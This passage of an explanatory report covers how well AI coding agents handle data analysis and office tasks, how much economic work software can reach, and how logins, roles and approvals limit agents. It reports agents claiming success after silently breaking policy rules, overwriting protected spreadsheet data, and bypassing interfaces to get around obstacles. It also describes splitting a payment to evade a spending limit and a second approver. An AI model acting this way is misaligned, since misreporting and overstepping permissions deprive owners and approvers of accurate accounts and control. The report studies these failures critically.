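A common cause is the join, which combines two tables by matching a shared column, such as a customer number. In one failure that Yan and colleagues describe, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side but didn't specify which rows belonged together. The program paired every row in one ranking with every row in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In another, a join dropped a whole year because it kept only rows with a match in both tables. *DataSage* (2025) describes an agent that tried to match dates stored as text with dates stored in a date format. Nothing matched, and the agent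 concluded that a marketing campaign had not affected sales.

Simple counts catch most bad joins. The agent can check how many rows went in and came out, whether each customer number appears only once in the customer table, and whether total revenue is the same before and after. Yan and colleagues' harness makes some of these checks automatically. For instance, it rejects a join with no rule for matching rows, and it stops a search for "United States" if a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada".

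Together with the harness's other features, these checks cut silent errors from 405 to 289 over 1,054 tasks. Among delivered answers, mistakes in combining or reshaping data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while mistakes in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a join has no matching rule, but it usually can't detect that the manager meant net sales when the agent used gross.

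Wrong units are hard to spot because the arithmetic can still be correct. In SkillsBench, an agent wrote itself a skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object and firmly stated that the scan was in millimetres. The resulting mass was off by a factor of a thousand, though every other step was correct. Li and colleagues report that the checker later accepted the millimetre reading as well, which suggests the task was ambiguous. Software that attaches units to numbers catches a program adding metres to kilograms, but not an agent's wrong guess about a file's units. A rough estimate of the object's weight beforehand would have exposed the problem.

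An unsuitable statistical test can be even harder to notice. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) finds that better models make fewer mistakes about what to analyse, but still choose or apply the wrong method. Say a drug trial takes 20 blood pressure readings from each of ten patients. A test that treats them as 200 independent readings will exaggerate the evidence, because readings from the same person resemble each other. The agent can check for this by randomly reassigning the patients to the drug and placebo groups many times and rerunning the test each time. Since the groups are now meaningless, a sound test at the usual 5% threshold should report an effect about one time in 20, but this test would report one far more often.

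The most reliable check is to compare the output with a known answer. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), open-weight models prepared data from a long-running survey. The weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and produced plausible tables, and the researchers found the errors only by comparing every cell with a correct version. Preparing a whole dataset by hand to make this comparison would defeat the purpose of automation, but a person can prepare a sample and check the model's output against it.

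Running the analysis several times also helps. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) found that a model that gets a near-perfect answer once may not do so again. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the runs may share a mistake. For example, both runs that used the millimetre skill produced the same wrong mass.

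## How well do coding agents do office work other than programming?

Coding agents now do many short office tasks well, such as entering an order or choosing the cheapest supplier. They finish far fewer of the jobs that take a person an hour or more, and they often report success after breaking a rule that no software enforces. Most of the evidence comes from models released between early 2025 and mid-2026, so the newest models probably do better.

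### From programmers' tool to office assistant

In September 2025 Anthropic renamed the Claude Code SDK the Claude Agent SDK. The SDK is a kit for building other products on Claude Code's harness. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Code for research, video creation and note-taking, and the harness had begun to run almost all of the company's major agents.

Claude Code required users to type commands in a terminal, which Hashim expected would keep most people away. He predicted in Transformer that this barrier wouldn't last, because a friendlier interface was fairly easy to build. Anthropic released one, called Cowork, on January 12, 2026. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose agent that reads, analyses and creates files on the user's computer. At first only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it, and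 only on a Mac. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), subscribers on cheaper plans and business customers got access later that month, and Windows users on February 10.

OpenAI also expanded Codex beyond programming. In April 2026 it gave Codex a built-in browser and the ability to operate the user's computer, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). On July 9 it launched ChatGPT Work, which collects information from a user's email, chat and file storage and turns it into documents, spreadsheets and slides. On a desktop computer, ChatGPT Work can also click and type in other programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) gives the example of a presentation that the agent updates whenever new feedback arrives by email.

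ChatGPT Work was largely a repackaged Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* points out that many of the advertised functions already existed in ChatGPT or Codex, and Willison calls the desktop version "a less intimidating skin on top of Codex". That OpenAI could offer its programming agent to office workers with few changes supports the argument that coding is a general skill, but it doesn't show how well the agent does their work.

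OpenAI reports that its finance team cut month-end closing and forecasting from days to hours. But it gives no error rate and doesn't say how long staff spent checking the results, so these figures don't establish how well the agents did the work.

### When an agent has to use the screen

An agent with a shell can work directly on files and call any API it has access to, but some software can't be used in either way. If the owner of the design studio wants a refund from a supplier whose old web portal has a claim form but no API, the agent has to fill in the form on the screen, as she would.

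The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, which replies with an action, such as a click at a certain position or text to type. The harness carries out the action and takes another screenshot. Some harnesses make this easier by drawing a numbered box around every button and link, so the model can pick a number instead of judging a position.

An agent may also need to see the screen when the result is visual. A program can confirm that a slide contains a logo, but it's easier to see in an image that the logo covers half the title. For formatted emails, Anthropic recommends that the agent take a screenshot of the finished message and compare it with the request.

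Some programs that seem to require clicking also accept commands. When Willison asked Claude Code to play a song in his Mac's Music app, it wrote a short program to search his library and start the song, using AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications.

Agents usually work better with text commands than through the screen when they can use either. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Programming with Pixels*, gave agents 15 kinds of software engineering task inside a code editor. The agents averaged 22.9% when they could use only the screen, keyboard and mouse, and 50.7% when they could also edit files and run shell commands directly. Programming is mostly text, so this test favours text commands more than photo editing would. But a lot of office work is also done on files that a program can read, such as invoices, contracts and spreadsheets.

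### A few general tools

In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent that uses both code and a screen could manage with a few general tools instead of many special ones for each kind of job. They started with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent with a shell, a Python session, a file editor and a text-only browser. They enabled the browser to take screenshots and added a search engine and a viewer that converts PDFs, slides and other files into text. They then ran the resulting agent, OpenHands-Versa, on three benchmarks without adapting it to any of them.

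GAIA contains research questions that require searching the web and reading files. The Agent Company simulates a software firm in which the agent must use internal websites and chat with simulated colleagues. In SWE-Bench Multimodal, the agent has to repair the visible parts of software, often with a picture of the fault. Both agents in the table used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

| Share of tasks completed | GAIA | The Agent Company | SWE-Bench Multimodal |
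|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 37.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% |
| OpenHands-Versa | 51.2% | 30.9% | 31.3% |

The new tools in OpenHands-Versa helped a lot with research and a little with company work, but made no real difference to programming. Soni and colleagues report a gain of 9.1 points on The Agent Company, but they compare OpenHands-Versa on a newer model with an older version of OpenHands on an older model. With the same model, the gain was 4.6 points.

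The results suggest that a coding agent is a good starting point for a general agent, but that a general agent needs much more than code. Searches made up 40% of the agent's tool calls on GAIA. Switching search services raised its score on the GAIA practice questions from 57.0% to 64.2%, about as much as switching to a better model might.

OWL, a more specialized system with separate agents for browsing, planning and searching, scored 58.2% on GAIA's practice questions but completed only 4% of the tasks in The Agent Company. It ran on different models from OpenHands-Versa, so its design may not explain the whole gap between the two systems.

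Some of OpenHands-Versa's failures weren't caused by its tools. In one task, it had to find a drinks survey on the company's file server and tell a manager the three most popular drinks, but it got stuck in a loop and never found the file. In another, it had to copy every issue marked "In Progress" from one system to another, but it stopped after copying some of them. Other failures had external causes. One GAIA question required an online dictionary, and the agent couldn't get past the site's CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

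### Running a company from the shell

The Odoo study by Ivanov and colleagues is a purer test of programming skill because the agent had only a shell, with no browser or ready-made functions with business rules built in. The researchers ran two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, on 20 scenarios. Each scenario required at least two linked decisions under at least two constraints, and the harder ones required at least five of each.

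In one scenario, a customer needs 40 office chairs within seven days and has a budget of $12,000. Another customer needs 30 within ten days and has $9,000. The company must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, spend as little as possible on purchasing, and never raise the list price.

Both budgets come to $300 a chair. Gross margin is (price − cost) ÷ price, so a chair that sells for $300 can cost the company at most $225. The agent has to check how many chairs are in stock, decide how many to build, and buy parts that are cheap enough and arrive in time. For instance, if the cheapest supplier took eight days to deliver, its parts could only go into the second order. The agent then has to enter all of this in Odoo as sales, manufacturing and purchase orders.

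After each run, a checker compared Odoo's database with the correct result on four points: whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest solution, linked related records (such as a purchase to the sale it was for), and followed the policy rules.

Claude's scores above 80% came from the ten easy scenarios. On medium ones, the agent tended to find a plan that worked but cost more than necessary. On the hardest, it failed to meet the constraints and didn't link its records. Ivanov and colleagues note that people would also struggle with many of these scenarios without a computer. But the agent had one, and could have written a program to compare the possible plans.

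GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Claude's, but it made more mistakes in the commands it sent to Odoo and scored lower on all four dimensions. Better programming would therefore have helped GPT-5, though less with the failures that Ivanov and colleagues found most striking, in which the code ran without errors.

The clearest of these is the agent's attempt to pick out American vendors by words in their names, such as "Northern". Three invented vendors show what such a test does:

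| Vendor | Country in database | Passes the agent's test | Allowed by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Lighting | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Northern Components | Canada | Yes | No |
| Lakeside Metals | United States | No | Yes |

Suppose the search returns a plausible list of vendors, and the cheapest is Northern Components, a Canadian company. The agent orders from it, and Odoo accepts the order because buying from a Canadian company is allowed. Since every step succeeded, the agent wrongly reports that it bought from an American vendor.

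Ivanov and colleagues suspect that training encourages this mistake. A model that learns to program gets constant feedback on whether its code runs and passes tests, so it may come to treat working code as a finished task. In software development, this assumption is often reasonable because the agent can usually run tests that describe the desired result. In the Odoo study, the researchers' checker tested for the policy rules only after the run ended, so the agent got no warning if it broke one.

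Before reporting success, the agent could have tested its own work by looking up the country of every vendor it had used. But an agent can only test for rules it remembers. In another scenario, the policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled separate days and reported that everything was in order.

### Jobs that take more than an hour

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. The median in the original OSWorld was about two minutes, and leading models complete around 80% of the original tasks.

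In one of the longer tasks, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to charges at the bank, and gets the employee's details from an earlier claim. Then it enters everything in an old web portal. While the agent is working, a new email changes what it should claim. It also has to ask the user about an inconsistency in the records that it can't resolve any other way.

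The agents worked from screenshots, but they could also open a terminal on the desktop and run commands. These are the best results for each of the three leading models:

| | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |

Dividing the cost by the completion rate gives about $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8 and $185 for Opus 4.7. An employer would also have to pay someone to check which tasks were completed.

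GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Some short tasks were also hard. On one booking website, the agent correctly identified the button that closes a moving pop-up advertisement, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

The researchers attribute few of the failures to poor clicking or programming. As in the Odoo study, agents lost track of constraints and didn't check their work. They also missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. No model spent more than 7% of its effort finding and fixing its own mistakes.

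GPT-5.5 relied much more on programming than Opus 4.7. It spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 split its effort equally between those and the screen. In a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the data inside a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases at the end. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. The comparison doesn't clearly show which approach is better overall, because the models also differ in other ways.

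Editing a file directly is fast, but it skips any checks an application would make when a person edits the same file. The two models bypassed the user interface in about a third of their runs, sometimes to get around an obstacle. Those cases raise questions about whether the models had permission to do so, as well as whether their work was accurate.

### A second model to check the first

Agents rarely check their own work, but a harness can make another model check it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a long task between three roles. A manager keeps a list of everything the task requires and assigns one piece at a time. An executor does that piece, on the screen or in the shell. An auditor then inspects the result, with permission to view the files and screens but not to change them. The manager marks the piece as complete only if the auditor has found evidence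 that it is, regardless of what the executor reports.

On a subset of 34 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate from 20.0% to 34.3%, or about five more tasks. WeaveBench has 114 tasks that mix the screen, the shell, code and a browser. On that benchmark, the completion rate of Qwen 3.7-Plus, a cheaper model, rose from 51.8% with Claude Code alone to 80.7% with the three roles.

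Ma and colleagues ran these tests on their own harness, which adds an auditor and also starts each piece of work with a fresh context, so the executor has less old material to sort through. They also gave their agents administrator rights on WeaveBench, which the official runs didn't have, so neither of their scores is comparable with the official ones. The gain from 51.8% to 80.7% is still a fair comparison, because both runs had those rights.

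An auditor would probably have caught the Canadian vendor if the manager's list had included the policy, but it wouldn't help with a rule the manager had left off, such as the one about consecutive days off.

### Partial credit and finished work

Scores for office work can differ widely because benchmarks count success differently. OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into an average of about 27 checkpoints. Its partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, while full completion requires passing all of them. If an agent had a 97% chance of passing each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, independently of the others, its partial score would average 97%, but it would fully complete only about 44% of its tasks (0.97²⁷).

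OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6% of tasks that Opus 4.8 fully completed. The closest earlier figure is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. Astra's result is an improvement, but the share of tasks it fully completes could be much lower than 72.6%.

Which figure matters depends on the job. If an agent drafts 25 of the 27 parts of a report correctly and a colleague can easily see which two are missing, it has saved a lot of time. But an expense claim with two wrong fields may be rejected.

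Benchmarks also differ in how much of the work involves the screen. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), and its graders compare the agent's files with hidden reference answers. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks use graphical software as the main tool. An agent that programs well but struggles with the screen should therefore be able to do more of the work there than on benchmarks that rely more on the screen.

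Three other well-known tests cover different amounts of a professional's job. Each GDPval task is to produce a single piece of work, such as a report or a set of slides, which professionals compare with one by a human expert. APEX-Agents has longer tasks from fields such as banking, consulting and law, in which the agent has to find what it needs across many files and applications. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects, and the agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept the result.

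A model can do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index. In GDPval, someone has already defined the task and collected the files, and a professional may prefer the model's report despite a few faults. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index can include drawings, video or 3D models as well as text, and a client may reject all of it because one file won't open. A score of 50% on GDPval would mean that the model's work holds up against an expert's about half the time, while 50% on the Remote Labor Index would mean that clients could accept the model's work on half of their projects.

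## How much of the economy can be reached through software?

Even an AI agent that made no mistakes in office work could do only the work it can reach through software. Estimates of how much work that is range from about 12% of US wages to 56% of job tasks, mainly because researchers count different things.

### Four things to count

The furniture maker with the fifty hinge suppliers spends part of her week on emails, quotes and designs, all of which a person could do at a computer. Her accounting package has an API, so an agent can write a program to create invoices. Her timber merchant takes orders only through a web page, so an agent would have to click through it on the screen. She can also upload a drawing to a workshop in another city, which turns table legs on a lathe and posts them to her, but somebody in her own workshop still has to glue and sand the tables.

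Her week therefore includes four kinds of reach, and a figure for one is little help in estimating the others. Whether work can be done remotely depends on where a person has to be, and remote work includes phone calls and negotiations. APIs and screens are features of systems, including many that no office worker uses. A buyer can order an object online, but people or machines elsewhere still have to make it.

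Most published estimates concern jobs and tasks, because governments survey workers about them. There is no comparable census of APIs.

### Jobs, tasks, hours and wages

The best-known estimate comes from the start of the pandemic, when Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, sorted nearly 1,000 occupations using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database built largely from surveys of workers. They ruled out an occupation if it met any of 15 conditions, such as most workers being outdoors every day or handling objects being very important. By this measure, people could do 37% of US jobs, which pay 46% of all wages, entirely from home.

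Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound because their conditions exclude only jobs that clearly can't be done from home. They count 98% of teachers as able to work from home, for instance, and counting none would lower the total by about six percentage points. The share is above 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom but below 25% in Mexico and Turkey.

A job can mix remote and in-person tasks, so *Consequences of automating remote work*, from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, looks at tasks rather than whole jobs. A researcher there had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each task in O\*NET could be done remotely, and checked a small sample by hand. The model judged 34% of tasks to be remote, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. Much of the remote work is therefore in jobs that also require someone to be present.

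A newer study, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), gives a much higher figure for almost the same list. It used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify tasks by whether they require a body. Gemini classified 43.9% as requiring one, leaving 56.1% that people could do mainly by digital means. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the gap with Epoch's 34%, because two other recent models matched Gemini on at least 93.6% of these classifications. The gap is more likely to come from a difference in the questions asked, since a task can be mainly digital and still require an occasional visit.

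The same study comes closest to separating access through APIs from access through screens. Gemini rated each digital task from 1 to 10 on whether an agent could do it through APIs and typed commands, and this feature was one of the two highest-scoring of the eight it rated. But Gemini had only a job title and a short task description, so "Prepare invoices" would get the same score whether the bookkeeper used a modern accounting package or an old program with no API.

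Counting tasks can also mislead because some take much longer than others. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, combined O\*NET data on how often workers do each task with a language model's judgements of which tasks take longer, and required the total to fit a working day. Language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records, according to an earlier and widely cited method, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's time. Most occupations look less exposed to AI when measured by time, though the most exposed look even more exposed.

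At the other extreme, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that 93% of 872 occupations contain at least one task exposed to AI. AI may still be able to do very little of the work in most of them.

The lowest estimate, from *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), is that AI can perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. Chopra and colleagues matched over 13,000 AI tools to more than 32,000 skills, valued the skills by what employers pay for them, and counted a skill as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool to perform it. The computing and technology jobs where adoption is already visible account for 2.2% of wages. The 11.7% estimate excludes robots but includes any skill that AI has shown in at least one setting, even if AI is unreliable elsewhere. Chopra and colleagues say the estimate doesn't predict job losses.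 Tennessee has adopted the index to monitor AI's effect on its workforce, according to MIT Media Lab's *Labor market has an iceberg problem*.

### Working from home is a test for people

Dingel and Neiman's 15 conditions test whether a job can be done at home, not whether a computer could do it. By their test, 97% of legal jobs and 87% of management jobs can be done at home. A lawyer can negotiate a settlement from home, but she relies on her client's trust, her knowledge of the other side and her licence to practise. A manager working from home still has authority over her staff and remembers what went wrong last year. An AI system with the same laptop has none of these things unless somebody supplies them.

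UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Schubert in which jobs that involve a lot of contact with customers or colleagues are harder to automate, even though companies that rely heavily on remote workers are the most eager to invest in AI. Benchmarks often leave out such contact. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* points out that success on self-contained tasks, which need little background knowledge, differs from success in a real workplace.

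The gap may narrow quickly. According to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), MIT researchers project that by 2029 AI could succeed 80% to 95% of the time at most of the tasks they studied. Success here means "a minimally sufficient quality level", which may be enough for an internal memo but not for a contract.

Remote-work estimates can also be too low, because software can do some work that people have to do on site. The test for home working rules out jobs that involve controlling machines, among others, and only 1% of production jobs, the group that includes power plant operators, pass it. But Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rank these operators high on their index of how easily developers could train AI to do a task. The operators mostly monitor and control equipment, so a simulator can reproduce the work and a program can check the result.

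### Power, water and other infrastructure

In a modern plant, programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) read sensors and switch motors and valves. A supervisory system collects readings from many controllers and lets control room operators send commands to them. Most large infrastructure works this way to some degree, but the amounts of software and manual work vary.

| | Largely run by software | Often isolated or manual |
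|---|---|---|
| Power | Balancing supply and demand, switching on the main grid | Nuclear safety systems, repairs to lines |
| Water | Pumps, tank levels and treatment at larger utilities | Valves under streets, pipe repairs, some small utilities |
| Factories | Individual machines, production planning | Loading, changing tools, clearing jams |
| Logistics | Booking, routing, tracking, stock records | Most driving, loading and handover |
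| Buildings | Heating, ventilation and door access in large offices | Most equipment in small or old buildings |
| Finance | Payments, trading, account records | Cash, some signatures and loan decisions |

Equipment can be run by software and still be out of reach of software elsewhere. A controller may have run the same pump for twenty years without any connection beyond the building. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's security guide, industrial control systems were originally isolated and used specialised equipment, but operators have increasingly linked them to ordinary networks.

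In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other federal agencies advised operators to disconnect control systems from the public internet and maintain the ability to run them by hand. In November 2023, attackers got into a controller at a pumping station run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff took the system offline and switched to manual operation.

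It's hard to measure what share of infrastructure is connected. Researchers can scan the internet for control devices, but a scan misses those on private networks and may include some that only display readings. Even a complete count would give a garden sprinkler the same weight as a city's main pumping station. It also wouldn't show whether a given agent has the access rights to send commands to any of these devices.

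### Ordering physical work

An agent can also get physical work done without controlling any equipment, by paying somebody who has it. For example, it can order table legs by uploading a design file to a machining service. The service's software checks the shape, quotes a price and takes payment, then machinists cut the legs and a courier delivers them. Printing services work similarly. A delivery company's API returns a price and a collection time, and a driver collects the package.

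A cloud laboratory lets customers run experiments through software. The customer sends a procedure in a form the laboratory's software accepts, instruments and technicians carry it out, and the customer downloads the measurements. Software can also hire people directly. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, let a program post small jobs for people, such as labelling a photograph, and collect the answers through an API.

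Each of these resembles a tool call. The agent sends a file and a payment, and a parcel or a set of data comes back. But feedback is much slower than in programming. If the furniture maker's agent gives the wrong length for the legs, it may find out a week later, when someone in the workshop measures them, and a second attempt takes another week and another payment. The agent is also limited to what the service offers, in the materials and sizes its machines can handle.

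These services give a buyer access to existing physical capacity, but ordering through software doesn't reduce the physical work the economy has to do. One agent can easily order forty table legs, but if every furniture maker's agent ordered ten times as many, the workshops would soon have long queues, and somebody would have to build more lathes and train more machinists.

### The bottleneck formula

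A simple formula shows how much the remaining work matters. Say a job takes one unit of time, and a share s of it becomes k times faster. That part now takes s/k, and the rest still takes 1 − s, so the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about splitting a program between processors. The table applies it to Epoch AI's 34% of tasks, Dingel and Neiman's 37% of jobs, the 56% of tasks that Gemini classified as digital, and a hypothetical 90%.

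| Share that speeds up (s) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| 37% | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| 56% | 1.39 | 2.02 | 2.27 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

With s at 37%, even unlimited speed in that part makes the whole only about 1.6 times faster. A tenfold speedup of that part already gives most of this gain. After that, bringing new work within reach helps far more than speeding up the same work again.

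Strictly, s has to be a share of working time, and none of the three estimates measures that. The difference can be large. For the massage therapist, 44% would give a maximum speed-up of 1.79, while 16% gives 1.19. The 37% can't be treated as a share of output either, because jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't are likely to depend on each other, as Dingel and Neiman warn in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*

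The formula also assumes that the list of tasks stays fixed, that no task can replace another, and that people spend the time they save on the work that hasn't sped up. That last assumption is reasonable for the furniture maker, who can spend the time she saves on paperwork sanding instead. Across the economy, it would require accountants to become roofers and nurses. If none did, and every product needed both kinds of work in fixed proportions, total output wouldn't rise.

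### Weak links

Economists usually relax the assumption that tasks can't replace each other. They use a number called the elasticity of substitution (σ) to describe how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. No substitution is possible when σ is zero. If σ is between zero and one, some substitution is possible, but every task remains essential and the scarcest ones limit total output.

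Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens to GDP if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of its cost, with nothing else changing. GDP is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the result is the same as that of the bottleneck formula with unlimited speed. The table applies the formula to two of their cases, software at 2% of GDP and cognitive work at an assumed third of GDP.

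| Rise in GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software automated | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work automated | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main results. With that value, perfect and unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%. This estimate counts only the tasks that software does now. The second row shows the case where coding agents take over other work as well.

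History offers some support for the weak-links argument. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats Jones's observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year.

In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, the range of automated tasks also grows over time. If AI follows past patterns, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the present trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth explodes by about 2060, but only after the last weak links are eliminated. Both forecasts come from a preliminary draft and depend on estimates of past automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT and call a "heroic measurement".

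Epoch AI reaches a very different conclusion. In its pessimistic case, σ is 0.5 and automating remote work roughly doubles US GDP. The formula gives a GDP multiple of only 1.5 for Epoch's 34%, but Epoch also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers take other jobs. That would enlarge the non-remote workforce by about a quarter and raise the multiple to roughly 1.9. In the scenario Epoch finds more likely, σ is 10 and GDP grows more than tenfold.

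The main evidence for such a high value is the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working remotely, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Epoch infers that remote work can easily replace work in person. But most of those people were doing their usual jobs from a different place, while others kept stocking shelves and treating patients. The pandemic is therefore much better evidence of how much work people could move home than of whether a hundred times more remote work could make up for a shortage of nurses. Epoch acknowledges that the share of remote work may be larger than it looks, but argues that automation would have a very large effect even then.

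Other critics accept that bottlenecks exist but expect them to ease sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti spread new ideas across all tasks, even though inventors have the most to gain from improving the scarce ones. If electricians were the bottleneck, for example, companies would have a strong reason to design wiring that needs fewer of them. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Neither critic offers a worked-out model, and Coey acknowledges this.

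A different reply is that people reorganise work instead of speeding up each step. Most of the work in a video rental shop was physical, such as shelving tapes and serving customers, so the formula would have predicted little gain from software. But streaming removed the need for the shop. Similarly, the furniture maker could stop assembling tables and sell her designs as files for customers to take to a local workshop. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* puts each occupation's tasks in order, which matters because AI may save more time on several consecutive steps than on the same number scattered among steps that people do.

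Jones and Tonetti allow for some of this. They define tasks broadly, such as "till the soil", and treat the ox and the tractor as new procedures for the same task. On that view, streaming is a new procedure for getting a film to a viewer, and the question is how many tasks can't be done without human labour. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks made up 5% of the economy's costs and all other tasks became infinitely productive, GDP would be about 3.6 times as large at σ = 0.3, and 20 times as large at σ = 0.5.

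## How do logins, permissions and human approval limit a software agent?

Most systems that an agent could operate through software check who is making a request before carrying it out. An agent that programs well will pass some checks more often, because they test whether the request is correct. Other checks require something no program can produce, such as a legal identity or another person's consent.

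### Paying a new supplier

Suppose the furniture maker has chosen a hinge supplier and asks her agent to pay the supplier's first invoice, for $6,200. The agent writes a program that calls her bank's API, and the program has no mistakes.

The bank first requires a login, so the agent needs a password or secret key, which it has only if she supplied one. Because the supplier is new, the bank also sends a code to her phone as a second factor, and the agent waits until she enters it.

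A software agent's login comes with a role that limits what it can do. Suppose a business owner wants her agent to pay a new supplier. She has given it the same role as her bookkeeper, who can pay existing suppliers but can't add new ones, so she has to add this supplier herself. The role also has a limit of $5,000 per payment. Anything larger goes to her business partner, who wants to know why they are changing suppliers. Once he approves, the bank compares the supplier's name with the name on the receiving account, checks it against sanctions lists and looks for signs of fraud. An audit log records who did what and when at every step.

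| Gate | What it requires | Does better code help? |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A valid password or key | Only after somebody supplies one |
| Second factor | The owner's phone | No |
| Role | Permission to add a supplier | No, the owner has to grant it |
| Spending limit | $5,000 or less | No, except by evading the rule |
| Second approver | The partner's consent | A little, by giving him clear evidence |
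| Bank checks | Matching details, no sign of fraud | Partly, by avoiding errors |
| Audit log | A record of each step | Yes, but the log doesn't stop anything |

The agent could get around the spending limit by splitting the payment in two, as with the shop's $199 refunds, but the partner would never see the payment.

Good programming helps most with honest mistakes. A wrong digit in the account number could delay the payment for days, and a program can check for that in advance. The agent can also attach the competing quotes to the approval request, which may save the partner an hour of questions, though he can still reject the request.

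An agent's lack of legal standing also limits it. A bank must verify the identity of a person or company before opening an account, and an agent is neither. The agent can fill in the form, but the account and any debts belong to the furniture maker.

### Keys, signatures and quotas

Security specialists divide these controls into authentication, which confirms who is acting, and authorization, which determines what that party may do. The code on the phone is authentication, while the role and the spending limit are authorization. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction and adds auditability, which lets everyone involved inspect the claims and credentials afterwards.

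Programs often prove their authorization with a token, a string of characters that a service issues and checks with every request. Under OAuth 2.0, a common standard, the furniture maker logs in on the bank's own page and approves a list of permissions. The bank then gives the agent a token that works only for those permissions, so the agent never receives her password. The token can expire after an hour, and she can cancel it earlier. Security engineers call the general rule least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires, so an agent that checks for unpaid invoices should be able to read transactions but not make payments.

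Code signing applies a similar check to the program itself. A developer signs the program with a secret key, and the user's computer verifies that the signature is genuine and that the file hasn't changed since. Many systems warn users about unsigned programs or refuse to run them. Even if an agent writes a flawless program, somebody with an accepted signing certificate still has to sign it, and the organisations that issue certificates usually verify the holder's identity.

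Rate limits restrict how often a program can make requests. If a service accepts 60 requests a minute, fetching 10,000 records one at a time takes 167 minutes however good the code is. A better program might fetch 100 records per request and finish in under two minutes, but only if the service offers that option.

### Lending an agent part of one's authority

The easiest way to give an agent access is to hand over a user's password, but the agent then has all of the user's rights. In an example from South and colleagues, a user booking a flight could paste her credit card number into the prompt and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but it will do so only if the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it. They would instead authorize the agent to buy from particular booking services, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit themselves.

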